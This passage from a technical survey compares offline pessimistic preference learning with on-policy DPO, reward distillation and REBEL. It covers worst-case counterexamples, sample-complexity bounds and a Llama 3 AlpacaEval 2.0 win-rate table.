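In their counterexample, each prompt has two possible responses, A and B. A is good and B may or may not be, except on one unknown prompt where the roles are reversed. The training data can't rule out that a new prompt is this exception, so one plausible reward function makes A bad and another makes B bad. The lowest plausible reward is therefore 0 for both responses, and the pessimistic rule has no basis for choosing between them.

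Yet the problem is easy to solve by picking A on new prompts and a response known to be good on prompts seen in training. This rule errs only if the exceptional prompt comes up without having appeared in training. With 100 training prompts, the chance of this is at most 0.4%, because a common exception would probably have appeared already.

Hanneke and colleagues give a general rule that also covers this case. The rule learns to tell which of two responses is good when the other is bad, then runs a tournament among the candidates. If there are $b$ bad candidates and all comparisons between good and bad ones are correct, each good candidate wins at least $b$ times and each bad one at most $b-1$ times, so the candidate with the most wins is good. They prove that this rule succeeds with enough data whenever any rule can.

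The pessimistic rule fails because it takes a separate minimum for each response, so every new prompt can be the exception. A single minimum over the average reward on all prompts would allow only one exception, so always picking A would have a worst-case reward close to 1 if no prompt is common.

But the failure returns when reward is measured against the reference policy, as Fisch and colleagues do. For a policy that always picks A, the worst reward function makes B good on every prompt and A bad on the exceptional one. Under that function, the reference policy does slightly better because it sometimes picks B on the exceptional prompt. The reference policy is the only policy whose worst-case advantage isn't negative, so the exact solution never improves on it, even if A is the only good response on almost every prompt.

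The example shows that a plausible family and plenty of data aren't always enough. But it uses good-or-bad labels and a choice among finished responses, so it doesn't establish that pessimism fails on ordinary preference data.

### Sampling fresh responses

Another way to address poor coverage is to collect new data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compares learning from a fixed sample with on-policy DPO, which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, gets them labeled and trains on them. The analysis assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a constant for each prompt.

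The paper first proves a limit for every method, including pessimistic ones, that learns only from pairs sampled in advance from the reference policy. In the worst case, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ in the policy's parameters takes on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient based on the features.

On-policy DPO needs about $C$ pairs in each round to get started, but every update then moves the policy closer to the target, so its next responses are more informative. Its total requirement is about

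$$\max\left\{\frac{B^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right\},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the parameters. With $C = 1{,}000$, $B = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 3,700 pairs, compared with 100,000 for a fixed sample, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

Reward distillation can be faster still. Its error can fall as $1/n$ with $n$ pairs per round, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for on-policy DPO, because a reward model supplies the size of each gap without the randomness of a binary label. However, the guaranteed bound on the error can't fall below the reward model's average error on the target policy's responses, divided by $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the average reward error is 0.05, the bound stays at or above 0.5. Fresh responses therefore solve the coverage problem in distillation but don't correct the reward model's errors, which ensembles are meant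 to address.

Repeated distillation also needs a fixed reference policy. *REBEL* measures each update from the previous policy, so the reward is applied again in every round. After five exact rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy is the same as after one round at $\beta = 0.02$. With more rounds, it eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. Keeping the original reference policy prevents this, as does subtracting the already learned implicit reward from the next round's target.

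The results with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) are consistent with this. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%. Preference distillation is the version that turns reward gaps into soft labels.

| Method | Fixed responses, 3 passes | Fresh responses, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 44.0% |

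*REBEL* peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The version that subtracts the learned reward was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.
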